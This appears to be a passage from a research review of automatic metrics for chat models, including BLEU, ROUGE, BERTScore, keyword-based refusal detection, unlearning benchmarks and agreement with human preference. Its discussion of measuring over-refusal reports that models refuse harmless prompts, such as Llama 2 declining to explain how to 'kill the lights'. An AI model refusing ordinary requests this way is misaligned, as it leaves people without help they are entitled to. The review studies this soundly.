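BERTScore should give the bare refusal more credit, since "assist" can pair with "help" and "this" with "that". But the compliant opening benefits too. Suppose its five shared words each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their partners in the reference, and "can" and "can't" have a similarity of $c$. The average is then $(5\times0.95 + c)/6$. If the bare refusal averages 0.85, the compliant opening scores lower only if $c$ is below 0.35. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is general, because the one word that decides whether the response is acceptable gets only a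 sixth of the weight, and would get less in a longer sentence. Many tokenisers also split "can't" so that "can" is its own token, which gives the "can" in the compliant opening a close match.

In the closest measurement, a caption experiment, Caglayan and colleagues found that swapping one content word barely changed BERTScore, but negation might have a different effect.

Embedding a whole response as a single vector avoids the averaging over word pairs, so negation could in principle count for more, but rewording also lowers similarity. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) had small language models rephrase exam questions, then compared each new version with the original using an OpenAI embedding model. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the rephrasing model and the vocabulary it had to favour. Another OpenAI model answered the best rephrasings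 about as accurately as the originals, so much of the lost similarity came from wording rather than meaning. If a faithful paraphrase lowers similarity by 0.07 or more, changing "can't" to "can" must lower it by more than that for the score to separate a reworded refusal from an offer. Saha and colleagues did not test negated questions, so it would be worth trying the method on pairs such as "I can help" and "I can't help" before using it to score refusals.

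Even a metric that handled negation perfectly would score some responses in the table above too low. "A domestic abuse helpline can advise you" differs in meaning from "I can't help with that request", so a metric that compares meanings accurately would give it a lower score, even though it is a better response for some users.

### Keyword matching as overlap with stock phrases

Many safety studies do without a reference for each prompt and use keyword matching, which classifies a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. In symbols, for a response $y$ and a list $L$,

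$$K(y) = \max_{k\in L}\; \mathbf{1}[\,k \text{ occurs in } y\,]$$

Checking a response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" measures its overlap with a set of very short references, in which only the best match counts. This avoids the length problem, because a long explanation after the phrase doesn't lower the score. But it misses refusals that use none of the phrases, and it wrongly counts helpful answers that contain one as refusals.

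On harmful prompts, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of responses that contain no phrase from the list, so a refusal that the list misses makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On harmless prompts, they report over-refusal, the share of responses that do contain a phrase from the list, so a missed refusal makes the model look more helpful than it is.

Saha and colleagues ran into both kinds of error with models meant to answer medical and legal questions for authorised experts and refuse everyone else. Their instructions gave the exact wording of the refusal, which apologised, said the model couldn't help, and advised the user to consult a doctor or lawyer. The models still produced "a plethora of variations". Matching on words such as "sorry" also flagged helpful answers, such as one that began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling"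 and went on to give advice. Sympathetic answers to patients often start that way, so this error is likely to be more common in medicine than in, say, programming.

They switched to an LLM judge, DeepSeek V3, and told it to count any attempt at an answer, correct or not, as a non-refusal. This avoids the problem of matching wording, but it counts a careful partial answer the same as full compliance. They give no error rate for either method, so their experience shows how keyword matching fails but not how often.

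Wang and colleagues provide numbers. They tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts each time but seven different sources of chosen and rejected responses. They then gave each tuned model 100 harmful instructions from a test set called AdvBench. Their main measure of unsafe behaviour is the share of responses that GPT-4o scored 5 out of 5 for harm. An appendix adds the keyword-based attack success rate. For the model Mistral-7B-v0.1 the results are:

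| Source of the preference pairs | Unsafe by keywords | Unsafe by GPT-4o | Mean harm score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses, ranked by a reward model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| Responses from six similar-sized models, ranked the same way | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.15 |
| Responses from eleven models, ranked the same way | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.41 |
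| GPT-4o's response chosen, own response rejected | 0.66 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| Original chosen response, own response rejected | 0.71 | 0.31 | 2.60 |
| Larger model's response chosen, own response rejected | 0.87 | 0.33 | 2.51 |

The six-model pool has an unsafe rate of 0.89 by keywords and 0.03 by GPT-4o. The two columns measure slightly different things, because a fairly harmful response that scores 4 counts as unsafe only by keywords, but that can't explain the gap. With a mean of 1.15 over 100 responses, the scores exceed 1 by a total of 15 points. The three responses that scored 5 account for 12 of those points, so at most three others can have scored above 1. At least 94 of the 100 responses therefore scored 1, the lowest possible harm score, while 89 contained no phrase from the list. If both measures cover the same 100 responses, the keyword method counted at least 83 responses as successful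 attacks that GPT-4o rated harmless. GPT-4o graded harm and not refusal, so some of the 83 may have been off-topic or garbled, but they were not dangerous, and an attack success rate is supposed to measure danger.

The datasets also rank differently under the two measures. The six-model pool and the human-labelled pairs are the two worst sources of safety data for this model by keywords, but among the best four by GPT-4o's scores, far ahead of the three sources that pair an outside response with the model's own. Wang and colleagues' main finding is that models learn safety best from their own responses. That source ranks first for all six models by GPT-4o's scores, but the eleven-model pool ranks first for five models by keywords and ties for first on the sixth.

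The two refusals quoted earlier suggest a reason. The apologetic one came from a model tuned on the eleven-model pool, which includes GPT-4o and several large chat models. It begins "Sorry, but I can't", which any keyword list would catch. The one that cites the terms of service came from a model tuned on its own responses. It uses "We cannot" and "This instruction is not appropriate" where the lists have "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate". Judging by the sample phrases that other researchers print, keyword matching would class it as a successful attack, even though GPT-4o rated it the safer of the two. A model tuned on a pool of chat models may learn their stock phrases along with the refusals, while one tuned on its own responses may keep its own way of declining.

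The keywords did carry some information. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two measures put the seven sources in the same order, except that the best two swap places. But without the GPT-4o scores, a reader could not tell that the keyword ranking was roughly right for Qwen2.5 and badly wrong for Mistral.

### When stock phrases are enough

Other researchers have found that keyword matching works well. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *SCANS*, developed a way to reduce over-refusal by adjusting a model's internal activations as it writes. Their test prompts included harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, which Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, refused to answer. They hired three people with no connection to the study to judge whether responses were refusals. For two 7-billion-parameter models on two test sets, XSTest and OKTest, the refusal rates from keyword matching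 were close to those from the human judgments.

Cao and colleagues explain that their adjusted models tend to refuse in fixed phrases, which a hand-made list can cover. Llama 2's refusal to kill the lights, for example, begins with "I apologize", followed by "I cannot". But their list also contains "I don't" and "It is illegal", which could easily appear in a good answer to a legal question, so a list that works on one set of prompts may need checking again on another.

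Training can make refusals even more uniform. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pre-trained models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones, and ended the response to every harmful one with a standardised refusal. A model that learned to refuse from those 200 examples will probably use their wording, and the researchers used string matching and human evaluation to detect refusals. Saha and colleagues also prescribed a fixed refusal, but got many variations. One difference is that they started from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already learned to refuse in their own words.

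To see how much the errors matter, suppose that a share $R$ of responses are refusals, that the keywords catch a share $\rho$ of them, and that they wrongly flag a share $\varphi$ of the other responses. The measured refusal rate is

$$m = \rho R + \varphi(1-R)$$

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated these quantities in *Unlearners Can Lie* for a detector that looks for refusal phrases and for single words such as "sorry" and "unclear". They ran it on 4,000 responses and treated GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts as correct. The detector caught 90.6% of refusals ($\rho$) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses ($\varphi$). Of the responses it flagged, 87.6% were refusals. These figures imply that about 15% of the responses were refusals and that the detector reported about 16%, because the missed refusals and the false flags nearly cancel out.

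The errors cancel out only because refusals were rare. On a set of harmful prompts where a model refuses 90% of the time, the same error rates would give a measured refusal rate of 82%, so the attack success rate would appear to be 18% instead of 10%. That is a serious error when measuring one model, but the measured rates can still rank models correctly. As long as $\rho$ and $\varphi$ are the same for every model and $\rho$ is larger than $\varphi$, a model that refuses more often always gets a higher measured rate.

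The comparison is unreliable when $\rho$ varies between models. If nearly all the harmless responses in the Mistral experiment were refusals, the keywords matched close to 90% of them after training on the eleven-model pool and little more than 10% after training on the six-model pool. A validation that combines several models can hide such a difference. Gu and colleagues report one set of figures for four unlearning methods together and measure the detector against another language model, so the figures don't establish that the detector works equally well for each method.

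Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, make the most explicit case for string matching, in a study of how three training methods shape refusal inside a model. They use it only to measure over-refusal, on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, and measure attack success with LlamaGuard-3, a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. They argue that a refusal of a harmless request is harmless, so a safety classifier will label it safe and miss the over-refusal. In their results for a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B after supervised fine-tuning, string matching found 36% over-refusal and LlamaGuard-3 found none.

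This rules out a safety classifier as a measure of over-refusal, but it doesn't validate string matching, since an LLM judge asked directly whether a response is a refusal would also avoid the problem. For human validation, Nguyen and colleagues rely on the check by Cao and colleagues, who tested older models with different training. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that string matching depends on consistent phrasing and that their list of patterns, which covers nine kinds of refusal, is incomplete. They suspect that it undercounts refusals by the base model, which has not yet learned the usual templates.

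The same weakness could affect the comparison of training methods. Adding written-out reasoning to the SFT data cut Gemma's measured over-refusal from 36% to 0.8%. Reasoning may well make a model better at recognising harmless requests, but it may also change how the model words a refusal. In the Mistral results, models with nearly equal harm scores differ by more than 35 points on the keyword measure. Having people label a sample of responses from each version would separate the two explanations.

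### When the model should not give the stored answer

Unlearning research uses references the other way round. It aims to make a model forget specific knowledge, such as somebody's private data, while keeping the rest. Several benchmarks compare the model's response with the stored answer it should no longer give, and treat a low ROUGE score as evidence of forgetting. Correct responses can again take many forms, from "I don't know" to a polite refusal, but here they score well because they share few words with the stored answer. However, a response that leaks the answer in unexpected wording can also get a low ROUGE score and be mistaken for forgetting.

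Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, illustrate this with the stored answer "The capital of France is Paris". The false sentence "The capital of France is Marseille" has a ROUGE-L of 0.83, which would suggest that the model has retained the fact. "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5 and "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17, which would suggest that most of the fact has been lost, though both sentences state it correctly. The last score is so low partly because the software seems to treat "Of" and "of" as different words, as well as "France," and "France". Ignoring capitals and punctuation raises the two true sentences to 0.67 and 0.5, but the false one still scores higher. If the fact were a patient's diagnosis, a model that disclosed it in a slightly unusual word order would pass the benchmark.

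Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which uses the question and the stored answer to classify each response as correct or incorrect. Six people checked its verdicts on 360 responses, and all six gave the same answer in 96.7% of cases. The judge agreed closely with them, while ROUGE-L agreed poorly. The checkers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, but this is unlikely to have swayed them much on short factual answers such as names and dates.

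The new evaluation changed the ranking of unlearning methods only slightly. On one set of questions, Singh and colleagues' method moved from second place to first, ahead of GradDiff. Their evaluation also asks each question in many different ways and counts a fact as forgotten only if the model never reveals it, so the swap can't be attributed to the judge alone. Their results on the original questions come closer to isolating the effect of the metric. A DPO-based method scored better on ROUGE than a related method called NPO (19.6 against 22.3, where lower means better forgetting), but according to the judge, the DPO-based model still answered 28.2% of the questions correctly and the NPO model 24.4%. These gaps between the methods are small. It is more worrying that, on the same questions, both methods looked more successful under ROUGE than under the judge.

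Their own method trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forgotten facts. Training it to reply "Don't know that" removed the facts just as completely. The researchers also checked for over-refusal on 400 questions about neighbouring topics that the model should still answer, each phrased in ten ways. Searching the 4,000 responses for the exact phrase "No idea" would have found no over-refusal, but 3.4% of the responses were refusals in other words and another 0.8% were strings of repeated refusal words.

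A model can also produce the right phrase without having forgotten anything. Gu and colleagues tested a method that trains models to say "I don't know" about dangerous biology. The trained model had a high refusal rate but still answered many multiple-choice questions on the same material correctly. The researchers therefore followed each refusal by asking whether the model was really sure that it didn't know. The correct reply is "Yes", which any check against a list of refusal phrases would count as compliance if it saw only that word.

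## How often overlap agrees with human preference

The examples so far show that overlap scores can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong on ordinary prompts. To measure this, researchers ask people to judge the same answers and count how often the scores agree with those judgments. They can compare pairs of answers or whole systems, and the scores can mostly agree with people in one comparison and mostly disagree in the other.

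### Agreement on pairs and on systems

Pair-level agreement works prompt by prompt. People see two answers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and pick the better one. Let $h_i$ be 1 if they pick $a_i$ and −1 if they pick $b_i$. A metric with score $s$ then agrees with them on a share

$$A_{\mathrm{pair}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(s(a_i)-s(b_i)\big)=h_i\big]$$

of the $n$ pairs. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

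System-level agreement is computed from each model's mean metric score and mean human rating over the whole test set. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), a study of translation metrics, uses the share of all pairs of systems that the metric puts in the same order as people do. Other studies report correlations, and *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for two kinds, one computed on each prompt and then averaged, and one computed between the models' average scores.

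A metric can agree with people on most pairs of responses and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose models A and B answer 100 prompts, and people prefer A's response on 45 and B's on 55. A metric scores A's response higher on all 45 prompts where people prefer A, and on 15 of the 55 where they prefer B. It agrees with people 85% of the time but ranks A first, 60 to 40, because its 15 errors all favour A instead of cancelling out.

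A metric that often disagrees with people on individual pairs can still rank two models correctly. Suppose people prefer model B on 60% of prompts, and the metric agrees with them 55% of the time, whichever model they prefer. It then picks B on $0.60\times0.55 + 0.40\times0.45 = 51\%$ of prompts. Over 10,000 prompts, it would rank B first about 98 times in 100.

*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings of translations into English was above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for single segments. By contrast, *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) reports that in another text-generation task, every correlation between a metric and human ratings was significant for single sentences. Only one was significant for whole systems, partly because there were far fewer systems than sentences.

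A high system-level correlation may also come from easy comparisons. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) repeats a warning that one very good or very bad system can inflate the figure. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how much the correlation depends on easy pairs. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which, leaving ties aside, is the share of system pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. On two collections of news summaries, with 16 and 25 systems, ROUGE had a $\tau$ of 0.45 and 0.73. When they kept only pairs of systems less than half a ROUGE point apart (on a scale of 0 to 100), about the improvement that a typical summarisation paper reported, the correlations dropped to 0.08 and 0, little or no better than chance. These figures are rough,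 because only about 24 pairs in the smaller collection were that close and the human ratings are noisy.

### Earlier tests of overlap

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), Liu, Lowe and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate replies to 20 Twitter and 20 technical-support conversations. Each conversation had five replies, including one by a person and one drawn at random from another conversation, so the quality varied widely and the task should have been easy for a metric. On Twitter, the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings was 0.34. On technical support, no metric correlated significantly with human ratings. The ratings of two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95.

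In the same study, newer dialogue models had clearly higher average scores than simple baselines on three embedding metrics, one of them much like BERTScore. Someone who saw only those averages might have concluded that the metrics worked.

In translation, the choice of reference can decide the ranking. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, compared three related English-to-German systems. The plain system learned only from translated sentence pairs, while the other two also used ordinary German text, which made their output more natural. Human raters scored the plain system lowest, at 84.5 out of 100 against 86.1 and 87.8. With the standard references, BLEU scored it highest, at 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. The human translators who write such references tend to keep the word order of the source, as the plain system did.

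The researchers then had linguists reword the references as thoroughly as they could. BLEU scores fell to 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, matching the human ranking. Raters had judged the reworded references slightly less accurate than the originals, so the most accurate reference isn't always the best one to score against. BLEU with several pooled references correlated no better with human ratings than BLEU with the best single set.

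Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, studied the setting closest to chat. They hired experts in seven fields to choose between two paragraph-length answers to questions from Reddit. ROUGE agreed with the experts on 58% of pairs and BERTScore on 57%. Always picking the longer answer did better, at 68%, and experts agreed with one another on 80%. On 1,923 pairs of answers from a question-answering model, ROUGE agreed with people's choices 53% of the time, BERTScore 51% and picking the longer answer 57%, while people agreed with one another 73% of the time.

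### BLEU on Chatbot Arena

Two years later, BLEUBERI, by Chang and colleagues, reported a much more favourable result for overlap. Mohit Iyyer worked on both studies. The researchers took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. They collected reference responses from nine language models, scored both answers in each pair against these references with BLEU, and counted how often the answer the user had chosen scored higher.

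| Rule for picking the winner | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | above 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

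Chang and colleagues report two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% where they describe the experiment. The higher figure fits better with results on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, where the larger model ranked fourth and the smaller eleventh. The choice of figure matters little for the comparison with BLEU, because with 889 pairs each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. The test can hardly distinguish BLEU with five references from either reward model, but BLEU's nine-point lead over the length rule is too large to be due to chance.

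This is a strong result for a formula that only counts matching words, and it is evidence against any claim that overlap is useless for chat. BLEU does well partly because a strong model's reference contains information about what a good answer should include. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer the user preferred also had the higher BLEU score, and it shared the two language headings and the figure 6.1 (billion) with Claude's reference. A reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, is much less likely to have such details right. With Qwen's references, BLEU agreed with human preference 60.9% of the time, which is worse than the length rule and not far from what Xu and colleagues found for ROUGE with forum posts as references.

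Agreement also fell as the gap in length between the references and the answers under comparison grew, with a correlation of −0.78 across reference models. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's 1.6 times. Chang and colleagues suspect that longer texts contain more unmatched *n*-grams, which obscure the signal. But BLEU's precisions divide by the number of *n*-grams in the answer, so extra text in the reference can lower the score only through the brevity penalty.

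The brevity penalty could explain much of the pattern. Take two answers of 100 and 80 words. Against a reference of 160 words, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.37, so the longer answer has an advantage of about 1.5 to 1. Against a reference of 450 words, the advantage is about 3 to 1, and the shorter answer needs about three times the *n*-gram precision to score as high. With very long references, ranking by BLEU comes close to picking the longer answer, a rule that agreed with users 65.1% of the time. But length can't explain all of the pattern, since neither the brevity penalty nor the *n*-gram precision reached high agreement alone.

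The benefit of extra references is hard to isolate for the same reason. Chang and colleagues began with references from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, then added o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max, in that order. The set started with one of the less useful strong references, and one of the best came fourth. BLEU bases its brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the answer, so each new reference could also reduce that penalty. Five references beat Claude's alone by about two points at most, which is within the margin of error.

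ROUGE-L and BERTScore, each with one reference from Claude, agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. The researchers also put scores from BLEU and a reward model on a common scale and averaged them. Even with a single reference, the average agreed with users more often than either score did alone, which would happen if BLEU and the reward model make different mistakes. The reward model has to score a figure such as 6.1 billion without a reference to check it against. BLEU can match the figure to the reference, but it doesn't measure whether a paragraph is clear.

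A larger test used 18,219 Chatbot Arena pairs with Claude's references and sorted them by subject. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same result can be written in many ways, so that an answer of "1/2" has no overlap with a reference of "0.5".

The good result for writing is surprising because the case for overlap is weak when originality counts. But this category also includes summaries, editing and role-play. A user who asks for a formal letter may reject an answer simply because it isn't one, and overlap can detect that kind of failure. The result doesn't show that BLEU can pick the better of two good poems.

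### What the sample left out

Chang and colleagues had little choice but to remove every pair that users had called a tie, since a tie has no winner for the metric to match. The two answers in a tie are about equally good, so the remaining pairs are easier to judge than the full set, both for the reward models and for BLEU.

They also dropped a pair if the prompt or either answer was under 10 words or over 512 tokens. The upper limit removes long essays and programs. The lower limit removes the shortest refusals and one-word factual answers, on which BLEU is especially erratic. The refusal "Sorry, I won't assist with this" has six words, so any pair containing it was excluded. They drew 1,000 prompts from the remaining pairs, had a language model sort them by task type, and discarded 100 that fitted no type. None of the 15 types covers requests that a model should decline.

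The 11 prompts dropped because a reference model would not answer are too few to have changed the result much. If BLEU had picked the wrong answer on all 11, its agreement with human preference would have dropped from 74.2% to 73.3%. Average agreement over everyday prompts can be high even if the metric fails on every refusal.

Some of the remaining prompts may still have called for a refusal, because a reference model can decline politely in an ordinary reply. Chang and colleagues don't report how many did. Even with a large sample of such prompts, user votes would be the wrong labels, since a user who asks for something harmful may vote for the answer that provides it. A test of overlap on refusals would need prompts chosen for the purpose and judges who decide whether declining was right.

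### Why similar models are harder to compare

The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair come from different models, often of very different strength. A study of preference tuning usually compares models that started from the same base and differ only in the last stage of training. Suppose that in 55% of Arena pairs one answer is plainly worse, because it is off-topic, badly formatted or wrong, and that BLEU spots this 90% of the time. Suppose that on the other pairs it agrees with users only 55% of the time. Overall agreement is then

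$$0.55\times0.90 + 0.45\times0.55 = 0.74$$

which matches the published figure. If only 10% of the pairs from two similar models contain a plain failure, the same metric agrees with people on 58.5% of them. The split is invented, and other splits would also give 74%, but nothing in the published figure rules this one out.

People find such pairs hard to judge too. Two of Chang's colleagues compared answers from two tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. On the 63 pairs where both had a preference, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

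A longer test set would average out random errors, but not errors caused by a consistent difference in style, such as one model giving shorter answers or using fewer headings than the references. Such a difference could make BLEU scores wrong in the same way on prompt after prompt, as happened with the three German systems. Pair-level agreement on Chatbot Arena can't rule this out, because it mixes many models and doesn't show whether the errors favour any of them. A closer test would rank several tuned versions of one model by human votes and by overlap, then compare the two rankings.

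### Human-written references, task by task

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested overlap with human-written references. They collected 438 prompts across 11 task types and sampled four answers to each from a pool of 32 models. They paired every answer with one from Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, which gave 1,752 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair without seeing the reference, and could call a tie.

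The researchers chose answers so that about half were longer than Llama's and half shorter. Always picking the longer answer agreed with people only 43.1% of the time, compared with 48.2% for picking at random. Length therefore can't explain overlap's success here, though it might partly explain it on Chatbot Arena.

Agreement is how often a method's choice matches the majority of three annotators, averaged over leaving out each of the four annotators in turn. The human figure compares the left-out annotator with the other three. A method can score higher than this because one person's verdict is noisy. The table also includes an LLM judge (Llama-3.1-70B) that did not see the reference, and similarity between embeddings from RoBERTa, an older language model.

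| Task | ROUGE | Embeddings | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| Open questions | 57.3 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| Questions about a given text | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| Extracting information | 65.0 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Free writing | 58.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| Rewriting | 70.4 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| Summarising | 55.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
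| Classifying | 50.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 69.8 |
| Checking facts | 70.3 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Combining several documents | 61.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 74.3 |
| All tasks | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 67.0 |

Each task has about 160 pairs on average, so gaps of a few points mean little, but part of the pattern is expected from how the metrics work. On questions about a given text and on checking facts, ROUGE agrees with people about as often as another person does. It falls about 9 points short of that on extracting information and 13 on reasoning over numbers, although those answers are usually just as easy to verify. Both similarity measures are close to chance on brainstorming, where one prompt asks what to look for when buying a car and a person's list of tips is only one of many good lists.

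ROUGE also agrees poorly with human preference on summarisation, the task it was invented for, perhaps because current models seldom write summaries bad enough to detect by counting shared words. It does no better than chance on classification, where the correct label may be a single word in a longer answer. Embeddings do much better on classification and on numerical tasks.

These percentages are not comparable with BLEUBERI's, because Lyu and colleagues kept ties, balanced the lengths and used several annotators per pair. When they replaced the human references with ones from GPT-4 Turbo, both ROUGE and embeddings agreed with people more often. They attribute this to style, since models write more like one another than like people. All of BLEUBERI's references in the agreement test came from models, so some of BLEU's 74.2% agreement may come from giving higher scores to answers that sound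 like a strong chat model. On Chatbot Arena, that style helps identify the better answer, but it helps little when both models have already learned it.

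## Which metrics preference-tuning studies choose and why

Preference-tuning studies usually compare several tuned versions of one model, where overlap with reference responses is least likely to show which answer is better. Some studies report BLEU anyway, while others use reward models, LLM judges or human raters. The reasons researchers give for reporting BLEU often justify using an automatic metric, but not BLEU in particular.

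### Overlap metrics in published studies

Overlap is still a standard measure across text generation. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) examined 110 conference papers, about a hundred of which evaluated a system. Automatic metrics appeared in 98 papers, human evaluation in 59 and both in 53. The survey counts BLEU 95 times, ROUGE 92 and BERTScore 40, apparently once per use rather than once per paper. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviewed 113 medical studies and found ROUGE in 74, BLEU in 60 and BERTScore in 20. Rating scales, the most common form of human evaluation, appeared in 36. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of work from 2020 to 2025, records LLM judges separately from other metrics.

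These surveys cover text generation in general, so they don't show how common overlap metrics are in preference tuning. The table below lists twelve preference-tuning studies from 2023 to 2026, selected to cover a range of metrics and reasons for choosing them. It deliberately includes several that use BLEU, so it is not a representative sample. It has no example of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark of difficult prompts on which an LLM judge compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model.

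Four of the studies use overlap to score answers to questions or chat prompts. PRO (Song and colleagues) trains a model on ranked lists of responses. *CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter for doubtful training data and tests its method on the same dialogues as PRO. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concentrates training on rejected responses that a reward model scores almost as high as the chosen one. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) tunes a model to follow the values in a document, such as a company's conduct guidelines. A fifth study, *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2025), uses DPO to improve translation from English to Slovene.

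The other seven studies don't use overlap with reference responses. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to give more probability to responses with higher rewards. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) combines users' preferences with the designer's goals, such as a suitable reading level. *β-DPO* (2024) modifies the DPO algorithm of Rafailov and colleagues, and *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) uses methods for estimating cause and effect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares four existing tuning methods, partly on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public test of instruction following. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) examines which evaluations preference data can justify.

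| Study | Data | Metrics | Reference or rival | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF | GPT-4 win rate | Rivals: human summaries, chosen responses | GPT-4 stands in for people, after a check against them |
| Song and colleagues | HH-RLHF | BLEU, reward model, GPT-4, people | Chosen response, as both reference and rival | BLEU for "text quality" |
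| Yuan and colleagues (RRHF) | HH-RLHF | Perplexity, reward model, people | Rivals: chosen responses, other tuned models | People may disagree with the reward model |
| Fang and colleagues | HH-RLHF | BLEU, reward model, people | Reference: chosen response. Rival: PRO | BLEU for "text quality", later "fluency and relevance" |
| *β-DPO* | Summaries, dialogue | GPT-4 win rate | Rival summary or response | Win rates are "fundamental" to the experiments |
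| *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* | Texts on hate speech and Hong Kong | Expected reward, win rate | Rival methods | GPT-4 is a "reasonable surrogate" for annotators |
| Padhi and colleagues | Questions generated from two documents | BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, LLM judge | Reference: model-written answer. Rivals: other methods | Overlap for wording and "semantic coverage"; judge because human studies were infeasible |
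| Badrinath and colleagues | HH-RLHF and two other collections | GPT-4 win rate, toxicity, reading level | Rival: chosen response | Earlier work did the same |
| Zou and colleagues | HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF | BLEU, reward model, reward margin, LLM judge, people | Reference: chosen response. Rivals: other methods | BLEU for text quality |
| Vajda and colleagues | Wikipedia, news, a public benchmark | COMET, error rates, BLEU, BERTScore and others | Reference: the benchmark's hidden translations | COMET tracks human judgment; nobody can tune to hidden references |
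| Zhang and Ranganath | HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant | Win rate from a trained judge | Rival: the model before tuning | Only win rate respects the preference data |
| Janiak and colleagues | AlpacaFarm, AlpacaEval, safety prompts | LLM judge on separate qualities, diversity | Rival: a "gold" answer | A single win rate hides trade-offs |

### Cost, comparability and a lack of annotators

The HH-RLHF test set has about 8,500 prompts, and Song and colleagues' main comparison covers 23 systems, so judging every response by hand would take nearly 200,000 verdicts. Even Zou and colleagues' much smaller human study, in which 20 people rated four answers to each of 30 questions, comes to 2,400 ratings. The work involved explains why these researchers wanted automatic scores. It doesn't explain why they added BLEU, because a reward model also takes little work to run, and every study in the table that computes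 BLEU against chosen responses also reports a reward-model score.

Vajda and colleagues mention cost for a different reason. They needed pairs of better and worse translations for training, and hiring people to produce them would have been slow and expensive. They therefore used COMET, a neural translation metric, to choose the better translation in 55% of their training pairs. They also used COMET to evaluate the tuned model, which risks favouring a model trained to raise its COMET score. Overlap with the benchmark's hidden translations is a useful independent check here, and BLEU, which measures that overlap, was made for evaluating translations.

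Comparability with earlier papers seems to be one reason for using BLEU, although no study in the table states it. The BLEU and reward scores that Fang and colleagues report for older methods match those published by Song and colleagues to the second decimal, so Fang and colleagues probably reused them. Reusing scores avoids retraining every older method, but it means the newer study has to use the older one's metrics.

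Such a comparison is valid only if the test conditions are the same. Zou and colleagues also report BLEU on HH-RLHF, but they sample five responses per method and report the highest score on each metric. The best BLEU score and the best reward can therefore come from different responses, and neither is comparable with a score for a single response. Published papers often omit such details. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* reports that 57% of papers from one conference series and 66% from another gave no details of how they implemented their metrics.

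Padhi and colleagues chose BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore because these metrics are well known and measure shared wording and "semantic coverage". They say they added an LLM judge because human studies were infeasible.

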